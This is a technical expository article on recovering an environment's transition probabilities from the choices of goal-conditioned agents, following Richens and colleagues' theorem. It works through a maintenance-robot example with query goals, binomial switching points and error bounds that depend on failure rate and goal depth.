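# Recovering environment transition models from the choices of goal-conditioned agents

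## The question, and the environments, goals and agents it concerns

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a robot or a game-playing program, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents choose actions to pursue a goal that a person gives them. Suppose an observer can give such an agent any goal and see which action it picks, but cannot look inside it or see what its actions lead to. Can the observer work out how likely each outcome is after each action in the agent's environment?

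Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices, with a known margin of error, if the agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The observer must know which situations and actions exist, since the goals refer to them, but does not need to know the probabilities beforehand.

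### Planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Two older problems also relate environment models, goals and choices. Planning means computing what to do, given a model of the environment and a goal. Its methods are well developed for cases where the model is known and the planner can see the current state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes dynamic programming, which splits a long decision problem into smaller ones, and model predictive control, which plans some steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.

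In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows how the environment works watches an expert and tries to infer the reward function (a score for states or actions) that the expert is pursuing. Ramachandran and Amir define the problem this way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising all the functions that fit.

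Richens and colleagues study the remaining combination, recovering the model from behaviour and goals. They point out that the ambiguity in recovering rewards also arises here. An observer must know the best behaviour in several environments to fully determine a reward function, and the best behaviour for several goals to fully determine an environment.

In earlier work, *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) watched people perform tasks with known rewards and fitted the model of the environment that best explained their actions, assuming that people act nearly optimally given what they believe. They needed several tasks to rule out a model in which every action leads straight to the best state, since that model would explain any behaviour on a single task. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the fitted model explained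 the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Reddy and colleagues recover the player's possibly mistaken beliefs and take the real physics as known. Richens and colleagues aim to recover the real environment, which they can do because they assume that the agent succeeds there.

### The environment

The running example is a maintenance robot, adapted from one that Richens and colleagues use. It looks after one machine and is always in one of three places: beside the broken machine, beside the working machine, or in the engineer's office. It has two actions, "repair" and "walk". Repairs often fail, something sometimes blocks the corridor, and a working machine breaks down now and then. While the machine works, the robot stays beside it whichever action it picks. The table gives invented figures for where the robot will be at the next step.

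| Present state | Action | Broken machine | Working machine | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken machine | repair | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Broken machine | walk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Working machine | repair | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Working machine | walk | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Office | repair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Office | walk | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the transition probability p that taking a in s leads to a given state s′ at the next step. The next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, a repair with a 0.3 chance of working on the first try has the same chance on the tenth if the state hasn't changed. A Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, also includes a reward. A controlled Markov process has none, so the goals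 have to be specified separately.

A transition model is a table of estimates of all the transition probabilities. It only needs to cover single steps, because multiplying their probabilities gives longer predictions. For example, the chance that the robot's first repair fails and its second succeeds is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Richens and colleagues call such a table a "world model" when its errors stay within some bound. This is a narrow use of the term, which Zhu finds still ambiguous in 2026, with researchers also applying it to video generators and learned simulators.

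### Goals

Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The smallest unit is a sub-goal, which specifies a set of acceptable states, actions or state-action pairs, and whether the agent must meet it now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must meet in order. For the robot beside the broken machine, one sequential goal with two sub-goals is "repair now, and at the next step have a working machine". The best possible chance of meeting it is 0.3.

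Richens and colleagues define sequences of sub-goals strictly. Once the agent reaches a sub-goal, it moves on to the next one, and if it misses that one the whole sequence fails. For the goal "eventually attempt a repair on the broken machine, and at the next step have a working machine", only the first repair attempt counts, so the best chance of success is again 0.3. If the robot could keep trying until a repair worked, it would be certain to succeed, and its success would not depend on the 0.3. In the environments that the theorem covers, the best agent can always reach a state eventually with certainty if there is no further condition, so the uncertainty comes from the "next" sub-goals.

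Goals can also offer alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a robot must either fix the machine through a prescribed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. In the small version, the goal might be "either repair now and have a working machine next, or walk now and be in the office next". The two routes begin with different actions, so the robot's first move shows which one it is taking. A goal of this kind is an either-or query. Goal depth, N, is the number of sub-goals in a goal's longest sequence, and goal width is the number of alternative sequences. This query has depth 2 and width 2.

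### Agents and their failure rate

A goal-conditioned agent is a rule, or policy, that takes the history so far and a stated goal and returns the next action. The history matters because the right action partway through a list of sub-goals depends on which ones the agent has already reached. A policy that depends only on the current state still fits the definition.

Real agents are seldom perfect, so Richens and colleagues measure them against the best that anyone could do. An agent has failure rate δ, a number between 0 and 1, if for every goal up to depth N and every possible starting state

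chance that the agent meets the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance.

In reinforcement learning, this is called a regret bound. At δ = 0 the agent must be optimal, and at δ = 1 every agent meets the condition. The bound is relative to the best possible chance of achieving the goal, so the agent needs a lower success rate on harder goals. If the best possible chance is 1%, an agent with δ = 0.1 needs only a 0.9% chance.

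In the either-or query above, walking succeeds with chance 0.9 and repairing with chance 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 needs a success chance of at least 0.81, so it must walk. From that one step, an observer who knows δ but has never seen the table learns that the chance of reaching the office is at least 0.9 times the chance of a successful repair. An agent with δ = 0.7 needs only 0.27, so it could do either, and the observer learns much less from its choice.

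This definition requires the agent to be competent, which can be measured, and sets no condition on how it reasons. Decision theorists have long inferred beliefs from choices. In the classic example, Leonard Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that most current AI systems violate those axioms. They also note that such beliefs need not have anything to do with the world, since it may be possible to assign a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

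In a variant of the result, the agent performs well according to its own internal model, whether or not that model is right. The same proof works unchanged, but the observer recovers the agent's internal model instead of the real environment. This is close to the work of Reddy and colleagues, but it assumes less about how consistently the agent acts on its beliefs.

### The assumptions and the theorem

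Richens and colleagues assume the following about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states.
- It is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other by some sequence of actions. The robot can always return to the broken machine, if only by waiting for the next breakdown.
- Its transition probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent sees the state itself at every step, not just signals that depend on it.
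- There are at least two actions. With only one, every agent would behave alike.
- The agent is deterministic: the same history and the same goal always produce the same action.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. For example, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully observe and to agents that randomise their actions.

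Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to any agent with a failure rate δ below 1 on all goals up to some depth greater than 1. The agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability, and the error of each estimate stays under a bound that tightens as δ falls and as the depth grows. For any fixed δ below 1, the estimates become as accurate as desired if the agent keeps to that failure rate on deep enough goals.

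The proof is constructive. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that puts a series of either-or queries to the agent and notes where its answer changes. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, regardless of how the agent was trained or how it works internally. Some interpretability research instead looks for models in a network's internal activations, for instance by training a small classifier to read a board position out of a game-playing network. An agent's choices are available even when a company keeps the network private, and they yield predictions about which states follow which, whereas the classifier only describes the present state. However, an agent with a good internal model and poor planning may fail too often to meet the bound. Reading its activations might then reveal a model that can't be recovered from its choices.

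The theorem is about the information a policy contains. A robot whose designers had stored the right action for every goal and every history would also meet its conditions, and an observer could compute the transition probabilities from the robot's choices even though the robot never calculated them. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

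*General agents need world models* appeared as a preprint in June 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published it that July. In the conference text, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) wrote that general agents "are" world models. The revised version, which also lists Alexis Bellot as an author, changes "are" to "contain" in that sentence and "need" to "contain" in the title. A year earlier, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related theorem about causal models, in which the agent must cope with changes in its environment instead of new goals.

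### What the authors conclude from it

Richens and colleagues draw much wider conclusions, first about the old dispute over whether capable agents need a model of their environment. A model-based agent learns or receives such a model and uses it to choose actions. A model-free agent learns from experience which actions work, with no explicit model. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, argued for doing without a model. He described mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices with no central model, only independent units that each linked perception directly to action. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free systems have since done well across many tasks, but they argue that there is no model-free path to a general agent, because training an agent to succeed at long multi-step goals also trains a model into it, intentionally or not. If so, the difficulty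 of learning a model is no longer a reason to choose a model-free design. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites the theorem as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents.

The same reasoning would also explain abilities that agents were never trained for. An environment model good enough for simple goals is in principle good enough for planning towards any other well-defined goal, so an agent that had to learn such a model may be able to do far more than its training tasks required.

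Richens and colleagues also see a use in safety. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on an accurate model of the agent and its surroundings, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out. But agents may become capable in domains that people cannot yet model. If the theorem applies, people could extract the missing model from the agent itself, and it would be more accurate the more capable the agent was, especially over long horizons. The lay summary of *General agents need world models* adds that people could use such a model to debug an agent's behaviour in environments they do not fully understand. The paper leaves procedures that would scale to advanced AI for future work.

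Finally, Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem limits what any agent can do. If success at long-horizon goals requires an accurate world model, then training an agent for a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning how the real world works, which is difficult because the world is unpredictable and data about it are limited. Where learning a model in advance isn't feasible, they expect no guarantee of success over long horizons. In those environments, an agent would have to keep learning while it acts, and could learn no faster than its interactions with the world allow.

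## Reading a probability from the choices of an agent that never errs

An agent that never errs (a failure rate of 0) is an ideal case, but it shows most clearly how an agent's choices can reveal a transition probability. Richens and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1, which estimates one such probability at a time.

Suppose the observer wants to know how likely a repair is to work. The tested state s is "beside the broken machine", the action a is "repair", the outcome s′ is "beside the working machine", and the true value of p is 0.3. The observer knows the three places and the two actions, but none of the numbers.

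### The query goal

The robot outputs only actions, so the observer has to offer it a choice whose best option depends on p. The simplest such choice involves a single repair. Suppose the robot is in the office, and its goal is "either take the action 'repair' now and then fail at one attempt to mend the broken machine, or walk now and then succeed at one attempt". The robot can achieve the first alternative with probability at most 0.7 and the second with probability at most 0.3. An optimal robot therefore starts with "repair", and the observer concludes that p is at most 0.5.

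The opening action works like a bet. In the office, "repair" does nothing, while "walk" takes the robot to the broken machine. After either action, the robot can still reach the machine and try to repair it, and the opening action doesn't affect whether the repair works.

One attempt shows only which side of 0.5 p lies on. Algorithm 1 gets a finer reading by having the agent bet on the number of successes in n attempts. For a threshold k, the query goal is to do one of the following:

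- take action a now, then try the tested action n times in state s, with at most k successes;
- take another action b now, then try the tested action n times in state s, with more than k successes.

Both branches require the same attempts at the same action, and together they cover every possible count. The action b can be any action except a, which is why the theorem needs at least two actions. If there is a third action, starting with it fails the whole goal, so an optimal agent never does.

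The goal has to be a sequence of sub-goals, two for each attempt. The first is "eventually be beside the broken machine and repair". The second is "at the next step be beside the working machine" for a success, or "at the next step be anywhere else" for a failure. The opening action adds one more, so the depth is 2n + 1, or 21 for ten attempts. A sequence of sub-goals can't express "at most 3 successes" directly, so the goal lists every possible pattern of successes and failures. Ten attempts have 1,024 patterns. At k = 3, 176 of them belong to the "repair" branch and 848 to the "walk" branch. The number of patterns doubles with each extra attempt, so the goal for a hundred attempts would be too long to write out, and an agent would have to accept it in a shorter form, such as a count.

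Time can pass between attempts. After a success, the robot is beside a working machine and has to wait for a breakdown before it can try again. The goal allows this because "eventually" sets no deadline.

### Why each branch has a binomial chance

If the attempts were coin flips, the number of successes would follow the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count in n independent tries with the same chance of success. The chance of exactly r successes is

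(number of patterns with r successes) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

Three successes in ten repairs can occur in 120 patterns, each with probability 0.3³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.0022, so the total probability is about 0.267.

The robot's attempts differ from coin flips because it has to travel between them and makes choices on the way. Its chance would be lower than the formula gives if it could get stranded, and higher if some route could improve its odds on an attempt. Richens and colleagues rule out both possibilities.

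Their Lemma 1 shows that, for any target state in a finite communicating environment, some fixed rule for choosing an action in each state leads the agent there with probability 1. To build the rule, they work backwards from the target. They first link to it every state from which some action might lead straight there. If some action in a remaining state might lead to a linked state, they link the first to the second, and they repeat this until every state is linked. In each state, the agent takes the action most likely to move it along its link. If it ends up somewhere else, it follows the link from there. Every try has some chance of reaching the target, and the agent can try any number of times.

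The slow part of the robot's journey is waiting for the machine to break down, which has a chance of 0.05 at each step. The chance that the machine is still working after 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The guarantee can fail in environments with traps or infinitely many states.

If the robot can always return to the broken machine, it can follow a simple policy. It takes the required action first, goes to the machine, attempts the repair, then returns and tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, regardless of earlier outcomes, so any given sequence of n attempts with r successes has probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

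It remains to show that no other policy does better. Checking every possible route would be impractical, so Richens and colleagues imagine an easier environment, with an added action that returns the robot to the broken machine from anywhere. Lemma 2 shows that an extra action never lowers an agent's best chance of meeting a goal, because the agent can ignore it. With this action, the robot no longer has to choose a route. Its best policy is to repair when it is beside the broken machine and use the imaginary action when it isn't, which produces the pattern with chance pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The real robot can do no better than this, and the simple policy achieves the same chance, so this is the best possible chance.

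Lemma 6 combines these results into the binomial formula for exactly r successes. The probabilities of the patterns can be added because no history can follow two patterns at once. The same policy is also the best one for every pattern. If different patterns required different policies, no single agent could achieve the sum. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* includes this point about the shared policy in its own version of the lemma.

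The best chance of the first branch is therefore the binomial chance of at most k successes, and the best chance of the second is the chance of more than k. These chances depend on the environment only through p, so the breakdown rate, the blocked corridor and the starting point don't affect them. If the robot starts beside the broken machine and its first action is "repair", that repair counts as the first of the n attempts, so the chances don't change.

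### Where the answer changes

The observer now raises k from 0 and notes the robot's first action at each value. The second column gives the cumulative binomial probabilities for p = 0.3 and ten attempts, taken from a University of York table and rounded to three decimal places. The third column is one minus the second.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Optimal first action |
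|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | walk |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | walk |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | walk |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | repair |

As k rises, the "at most" branch gets easier and the other gets harder, so an optimal agent changes its answer only once. The switching point k* is the smallest k at which the agent takes the tested action first. Here, k* = 3.

This number is the median of the binomial distribution, a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The robot chooses "repair" at k = 3, so 3 or fewer successes must be at least as likely as more than 3. It chooses "walk" at k = 2, so 3 or more must be at least as likely as fewer than 3. If the two branches tie, an optimal agent may choose either, but then both possible switching points are medians.

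The median is useful because it lies close to np, the average number of successes. Kaas and Buhrman show in *A note on the median of the binomial distribution* that a whole number is a median if it differs from np by no more than p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Here np is exactly 3, so the median is 3. The proof by Richens and colleagues only requires the median to be within 1 of np. Their informal overview gives the median as p(n + 1) rounded down, but that is the formula for the most likely count. The two usually agree, but with two attempts at p = 0.3, the most likely count is 0 and the median is 1.

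Dividing k* by n gives 3/10 = 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. Algorithm 1 returns (k* − 1/2)/n instead, which is 0.25.

The half in the estimate (k* − 1/2)/n comes from the part of the proof about nearly perfect agents. There, Richens and colleagues approximate the binomial distribution by a normal curve, which puts np between k* − 1 and k*, and they take the midpoint. For this robot, the correction makes the estimate worse. Each answer depends on whether p is above or below a fixed cut-off, the value at which the two branches would be equally likely. With ten attempts, the cut-off is about 0.259 for k = 2 and about 0.355 for k = 3. The robot's answers show that p is between these two values, so 0.25 is too low. In the part of the proof that covers every failure rate, Richens and colleagues use k*/n. The two estimates differ by 1/(2n), which matters little when n is large.

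Ten attempts cannot narrow p further than the range from 0.259 to 0.355. A robot in an environment with p = 0.35 would give the same answers as this one, since the chance of at most 3 successes is 0.514 and the chance of at most 2 is only 0.262. To tell the two environments apart, the observer needs a goal with more attempts.

With a hundred attempts, the chance of at most 29 successes is 0.462 and the chance of at most 30 is 0.549. The robot therefore opens with "walk" up to k = 29 and with "repair" from k = 30 onward. Algorithm 1 returns 29.5/100 = 0.295, and k*/n gives 0.30. The robot's choices imply that p is between about 0.296 and 0.306. This range is about a tenth as wide as with ten attempts, but the goal is now 201 sub-goals deep.

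### Rare and certain outcomes

The switching point is 0 for an outcome that never happens, because "at most 0 successes" is then certain, and n for an outcome that always happens. In both cases k*/n is exactly right. But an optimal agent also switches at 0 for outcomes that are merely rare. With ten attempts, it does so whenever p is below about 0.067, because no successes is then more likely than at least one. The table shows the effect on some of the robot's transitions.

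| Transition | True p | k*/n with 10 attempts | k*/n with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken machine, repair → working machine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Broken machine, walk → office | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Working machine, repair → broken machine | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Broken machine, repair → office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office, walk → broken machine | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

With ten attempts, the observer recovers a model in which the machine never breaks down once it works. That model's single-step predictions would be off by only 0.05, but its predictions a hundred steps ahead would be badly wrong. With a hundred attempts, the model includes breakdowns, and the threshold below which it omits an outcome falls to about 0.007.

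The proof starts the search at k = 0, but the pseudocode starts at k = 1. The pseudocode therefore gives an impossible outcome k* = 1 and an estimate of 1/(2n), which is 0.005 with a hundred attempts. Starting at 0 while still subtracting the half would be worse, because the estimate would be negative. These errors are small, but they add up when a state and action have many impossible outcomes. Starting at 0 and using k*/n as the estimate avoids the problem.

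### Filling in the whole table

To recover the full transition model, the observer repeats the procedure for each combination of state, action and outcome. The robot's environment has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, but Richens and colleagues state Lemma 6 only for outcomes that differ from the tested state, which leaves 12. The observer finds the probability of staying in the same state by subtraction, because the probabilities of all outcomes of an action add up to 1. For a repair on the broken machine, the observer finds 0.3 for the working machine and 0 for the office, so the probability that the machine stays broken is 0.7.

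With subtraction, the errors in all the other estimates may add up in the last one, but it seems avoidable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* states the binomial result without the restriction, and the argument still works, because a robot that ends an attempt where it started doesn't have to go back before trying again.

The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiments has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the observer tries the thresholds one by one, each combination takes up to n queries, so n = 100 attempts means up to 200,000 queries in total.

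Richens and colleagues suggest binary search instead. The observer starts in the middle and halves the range with each answer, which works because an optimal agent changes its answer only once. For the robot's repair, the observer would try the thresholds 50, 25, 38, 32, 29, 31 and 30 to find that the switch is at 30. Seven queries are always enough for a hundred attempts, so the 2,000 combinations need at most 14,000. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of n, so a thousand attempts would take only ten queries per combination. An imperfect agent may change its answer more than once near the switching point, so binary search can find a different threshold from a one-by-one search.

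The one-by-one search takes far fewer queries than its worst case suggests, because it stops at the switching point, which is close to np. The probabilities of all outcomes of one action in a given state add up to 1, so the switching points for the 20 outcomes add up to about n. The search therefore takes roughly n + 20 queries for that state and action, not 20n. With a hundred attempts, it takes about 12,000 queries for the whole environment, slightly fewer than the limit for binary search. Binary search needs fewer queries for larger n. At a thousand attempts, it takes about 20,000, while the one-by-one search takes about 102,000.

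### What the observer has to know

The algorithm's only input from the agent is the agent's first action for each goal. *General agents need world models* describes the algorithm as "unsupervised", meaning that it needs no examples of correct answers. It also doesn't need a record of the agent's past behaviour.

The method also doesn't need the agent to carry out the goal. The n attempts exist only in the goal's wording, so the observer can stop the robot as soon as it has picked its first action and can start every query from the same place. With at most 7 queries for each of the 12 combinations, or 84 in total, the observer could estimate every transition probability to within about 0.01, including how often a working machine breaks down, without the robot leaving the office.

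An observer who could watch real repairs might estimate the chance of success by counting successes. After a hundred repairs, that estimate would typically be off by about 0.046, because the count depends on luck. An optimal agent's answers depend on the exact chances and involve no luck, so the error of an estimate based on them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error of a count shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

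This method assumes that the agent is optimal, which its choices alone can't confirm. If the robot went back and forth between "walk" and "repair" as k rose, the observer would know that something was wrong. But if the robot planned perfectly while wrongly taking the chance of a successful repair to be 0.5, then with ten attempts it would switch once from "walk" to "repair", at k = 5, and the observer would put p at 0.5. The mistake would only show if the robot had to carry out its goals. At k = 4 it would open with "walk" and succeed 15% of the time, while a robot that opened with "repair" could succeed 85% of the time.

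## How the error depends on failure rate and goal depth

At k = 4, the robot that wrongly put the chance of a successful repair at 0.5 fell 82% short of the best possible chance of achieving its goal, so its failure rate was at least 0.82. An observer who knew that the failure rate was no more than 0.5 could have ruled out this mistake.

A limit on an agent's failure rate therefore also limits how misleading its answers can be. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues gives the resulting bound on the error of each recovered probability, for any failure rate δ below 1.

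### What an imperfect agent's choice proves

Suppose the agent opens with "repair", which commits it to at most k successes. Its chance of meeting the goal can't be higher than the best chance on that branch. It also can't be lower than (1 − δ) times the best chance for the whole goal, which is at least the best chance on the other branch. The observer can conclude that

chance of at most k successes ≥ (1 − δ) × chance of more than k successes.

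If the agent's first action is "walk", the same holds with the two chances swapped. The observer uses only this first action, so it doesn't matter whether the agent falls short by choosing the worse branch or by making mistakes later.

When δ = 0, the argument for the perfect agent applies. When δ is larger, the agent may choose the worse branch if the two branches have similar chances of success. The table shows how large the robot's failure rate must be before it can choose the worse branch, for p = 0.3 and ten attempts.

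| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better opening | Failure rate that permits the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | walk | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | walk | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | walk | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | repair | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | repair | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | repair | 0.95 |

A robot with δ = 0.2 must give the better answer every time, so it still switches at k = 3. At δ = 0.5 the robot must still walk at k = 1 and repair at k = 4, but it can do either at k = 2 and k = 3. Its switching point may be 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate k*/n may be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. At δ = 0.9 the switching point can be anything from 1 to 5.

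If the robot changes its answer more than once in this range, a one-by-one search may stop at 2 and a binary search at 4. Either result works for the theorem, because the proof only requires a k* at which the agent opens with "repair" after opening with "walk" at k* − 1. The outcome "at most n successes" is certain in n attempts, so for any δ below 1 the agent has to open with "repair" at k = n, and the search always finds a switching point.

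The two chances in a query add up to 1, so the two answers on either side of the switch imply that

- the chance of at most k* successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ);
- the chance of at least k* successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

At δ = 0 this fraction is 1/2, and k* is the median. The fraction falls to 1/3 at δ = 0.5 and 1/11 at δ = 0.9, so k* can lie anywhere in a band around the median that widens as δ grows.

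An observer who doesn't know p can use the same two conditions to find which values of p would allow the agent's switching point. For a switch at 3 with ten attempts, p lies between 0.259 and 0.355 if the agent is perfect. The range widens to 0.240 to 0.376 if the failure rate may be as high as 0.2, and to 0.204 to 0.420 if it may be as high as 0.5.

### The general bound

To turn the band into a formula, Richens and colleagues need to know how far k* can be from the average number of successes, np. The number of successes has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which is about 1.45 for the robot's ten attempts. They use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which bounds the chance of landing t or more standard deviations above the average by 1/(1 + t²) for any distribution.

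Suppose that k* is t standard deviations above np. By the inequality, the chance of at least k* successes is at most 1/(1 + t²). By the agent's answers, it is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Both can be true only if

1 + t² ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1 + 1/(1 − δ),

so t is at most 1/√(1 − δ). If k* is below np, the same argument applies to the number of failures. Either way, k* is within √(np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of np. Dividing by n, and replacing n by (N − 1)/2 because n attempts need a goal of depth 2n + 1, gives the theorem's bound:

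|k*/n − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

All the queries have odd depth, so an even N allows no more attempts than N − 1 does.

The next table gives the bound for the robot's repair, with p = 0.3. The last two columns show the largest error k*/n can actually have, calculated from the binomial probabilities.

| Depth N | Attempts n | Bound, δ = 0 | Bound, δ = 0.5 | Bound, δ = 0.9 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
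|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.0145 | 0.0205 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

The error bound shrinks with the square root of the goal depth, so the observer needs goals about a hundred times as deep to make it ten times smaller. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fail at nine out of ten goals that a perfect agent would achieve, yet its bound is only about three times as large, and ten times as many attempts remove that difference.

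The formula contains p, which the observer is trying to find. The bound is largest at p = 0.5, so setting p = 0.5 gives a limit that holds for every p. With a hundred attempts and δ = 0.5, that limit is 0.071.

The actual errors are much smaller than the bound because the bound relies on the Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution, including ones with far heavier tails than the binomial. The gap is widest for a perfect agent, where the bound is one standard deviation of the count but the median is always within 1 of np.

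### A sharper estimate for good agents

For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues therefore replace the Chebyshev inequality with a normal approximation. When n is large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. In the form the paper uses, the Berry–Esseen theorem limits the difference in any cumulative probability to at most 1/(2√(np(1 − p))), or about 0.035 for the robot's repair with a thousand attempts.

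For small δ, the fraction (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is about 1/2 − δ/4. Near the middle of a normal curve, the cumulative probability rises almost in a straight line, and a change of ε in probability corresponds to about 2.5ε standard deviations (the exact factor is √(2π)). A failure rate of δ can therefore move k* by about 0.63δ standard deviations. The standard deviation of the count grows like √n, so after dividing by n this part of the error shrinks like δ/√n. The gap between the binomial and the normal curve can move k* by a little over one attempt, however large n is, and so contributes an error of order 1/n. Another half an attempt comes from k* being a whole number. Using (k* − 1/2)/n as the estimate, the total is approximately

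error ≤ δ√(πp(1 − p)/(8n)) + (1/n)(1/2 + √(2π)/2).

The second term is about 1.75/n. The published formula makes it about 3/n because it has √(2π) where the preceding steps give half of that. This mistake doesn't affect the scaling, which the theorem states as order δ/√n plus order 1/n.

For the robot's repair with δ = 0.1 and a thousand attempts, the sharper formula gives an error of about 0.0027, and the general bound gives 0.015. At this failure rate, the 1/n term is the larger of the two terms up to about 3,700 attempts, so until then a slightly imperfect agent is almost as informative as a perfect one.

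This formula requires np(1 − p) to be large and δ² to be small. With ten attempts, np(1 − p) is only 2.1, and at δ = 0.9 the switching point can lie far into the tail of the curve, where the straight-line approximation fails. The general bound applies in those cases.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, derive a rival bound for failure rates below 0.5:

error ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

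Their bound has a 1/n term where the general bound has 1/√n. They compared both bounds with the measured error in a 20-state grid environment, on transitions where their test showed the agent to be reliable. With a hundred attempts and δ = 0.01, the general bound exceeded the average measured error by 0.053, and theirs by 0.0035.

However, the second term of this bound doesn't shrink with depth. For the robot's repair at δ = 0.1, the rival bound is 0.032 with a hundred attempts, and the general bound is 0.048. The general bound becomes smaller at about 300 attempts, and at a thousand it is 0.015, while the rival bound is 0.027.

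The error floor comes from the queries Lu and colleagues use, which ask the agent to choose between exactly k and exactly k + 1 successes in n attempts. With many attempts, neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so an agent with δ = 0.1 may switch anywhere between about 0.28n and 0.32n, however large n is. The original queries ask the agent to choose between at most k and more than k successes, and the same agent with a thousand attempts has to switch at 299, 300 or 301. This makes the original queries much more informative for an imperfect agent with long goals.

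### Keeping the same failure rate at every depth

For any fixed δ below 1, the product (N − 1)(1 − δ) grows without limit as N grows, so the bound falls to zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a failure rate close to 1 must contain a highly accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

This is because long goals magnify small mistakes. Suppose the robot plans perfectly but estimates the chance of a successful repair as 0.31 instead of 0.3. With ten attempts, it answers every query exactly as a perfect agent would. With more attempts, it starts with "walk" at some thresholds where "repair" is better, and the loss from the worst of these choices grows with n.

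| Attempts n | Threshold with the worst choice | Robot's chance of success | Best possible chance | Shortfall | General bound at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 18% | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 309 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 66% | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 3,099 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 98% | 0.037 |

Any fixed mistake about p, however small, pushes the failure rate towards 1 as the goals get longer. An agent whose failure rate stays below 0.9 at every depth therefore can't have such a mistake, which is why the theorem allows p to be recovered to any accuracy. This premise is very demanding, because real agents have fixed mistakes.

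For such an agent, deeper goals eventually make the error bound larger. The estimate of p from the robot's answers is 0.31 in all three rows, an error of 0.01, but the bound is smaller with a thousand attempts than with ten thousand. An observer who has measured the failure rate at several depths gets the smallest bound at the depth where (N − 1)(1 − δ) is largest.

The theorem's premise also covers goals that need skill at every stage, where small losses multiply. On long goals of this kind, even a failure rate of 0.9 requires nearly optimal choices at each sub-goal. If an agent loses the same fraction of its best possible chance of success at each sub-goal, it can lose only about 0.12% at each to keep its failure rate at 0.9 over 2,001 sub-goals. At depth 21, it could lose about 10% at each.

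Lu and colleagues use this to prove that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate under a fixed bound below 1 at all goal depths, provided that it is deterministic and its actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If the agent's chance of achieving some goal is a fraction γ below the best possible, they build a longer goal that requires achieving the original one m times, returning to the starting point in between. The agent's chance of achieving the longer goal is at most (1 − γ)ᵐ of the best possible. At γ = 0.1, this falls below a tenth after 22 repetitions.

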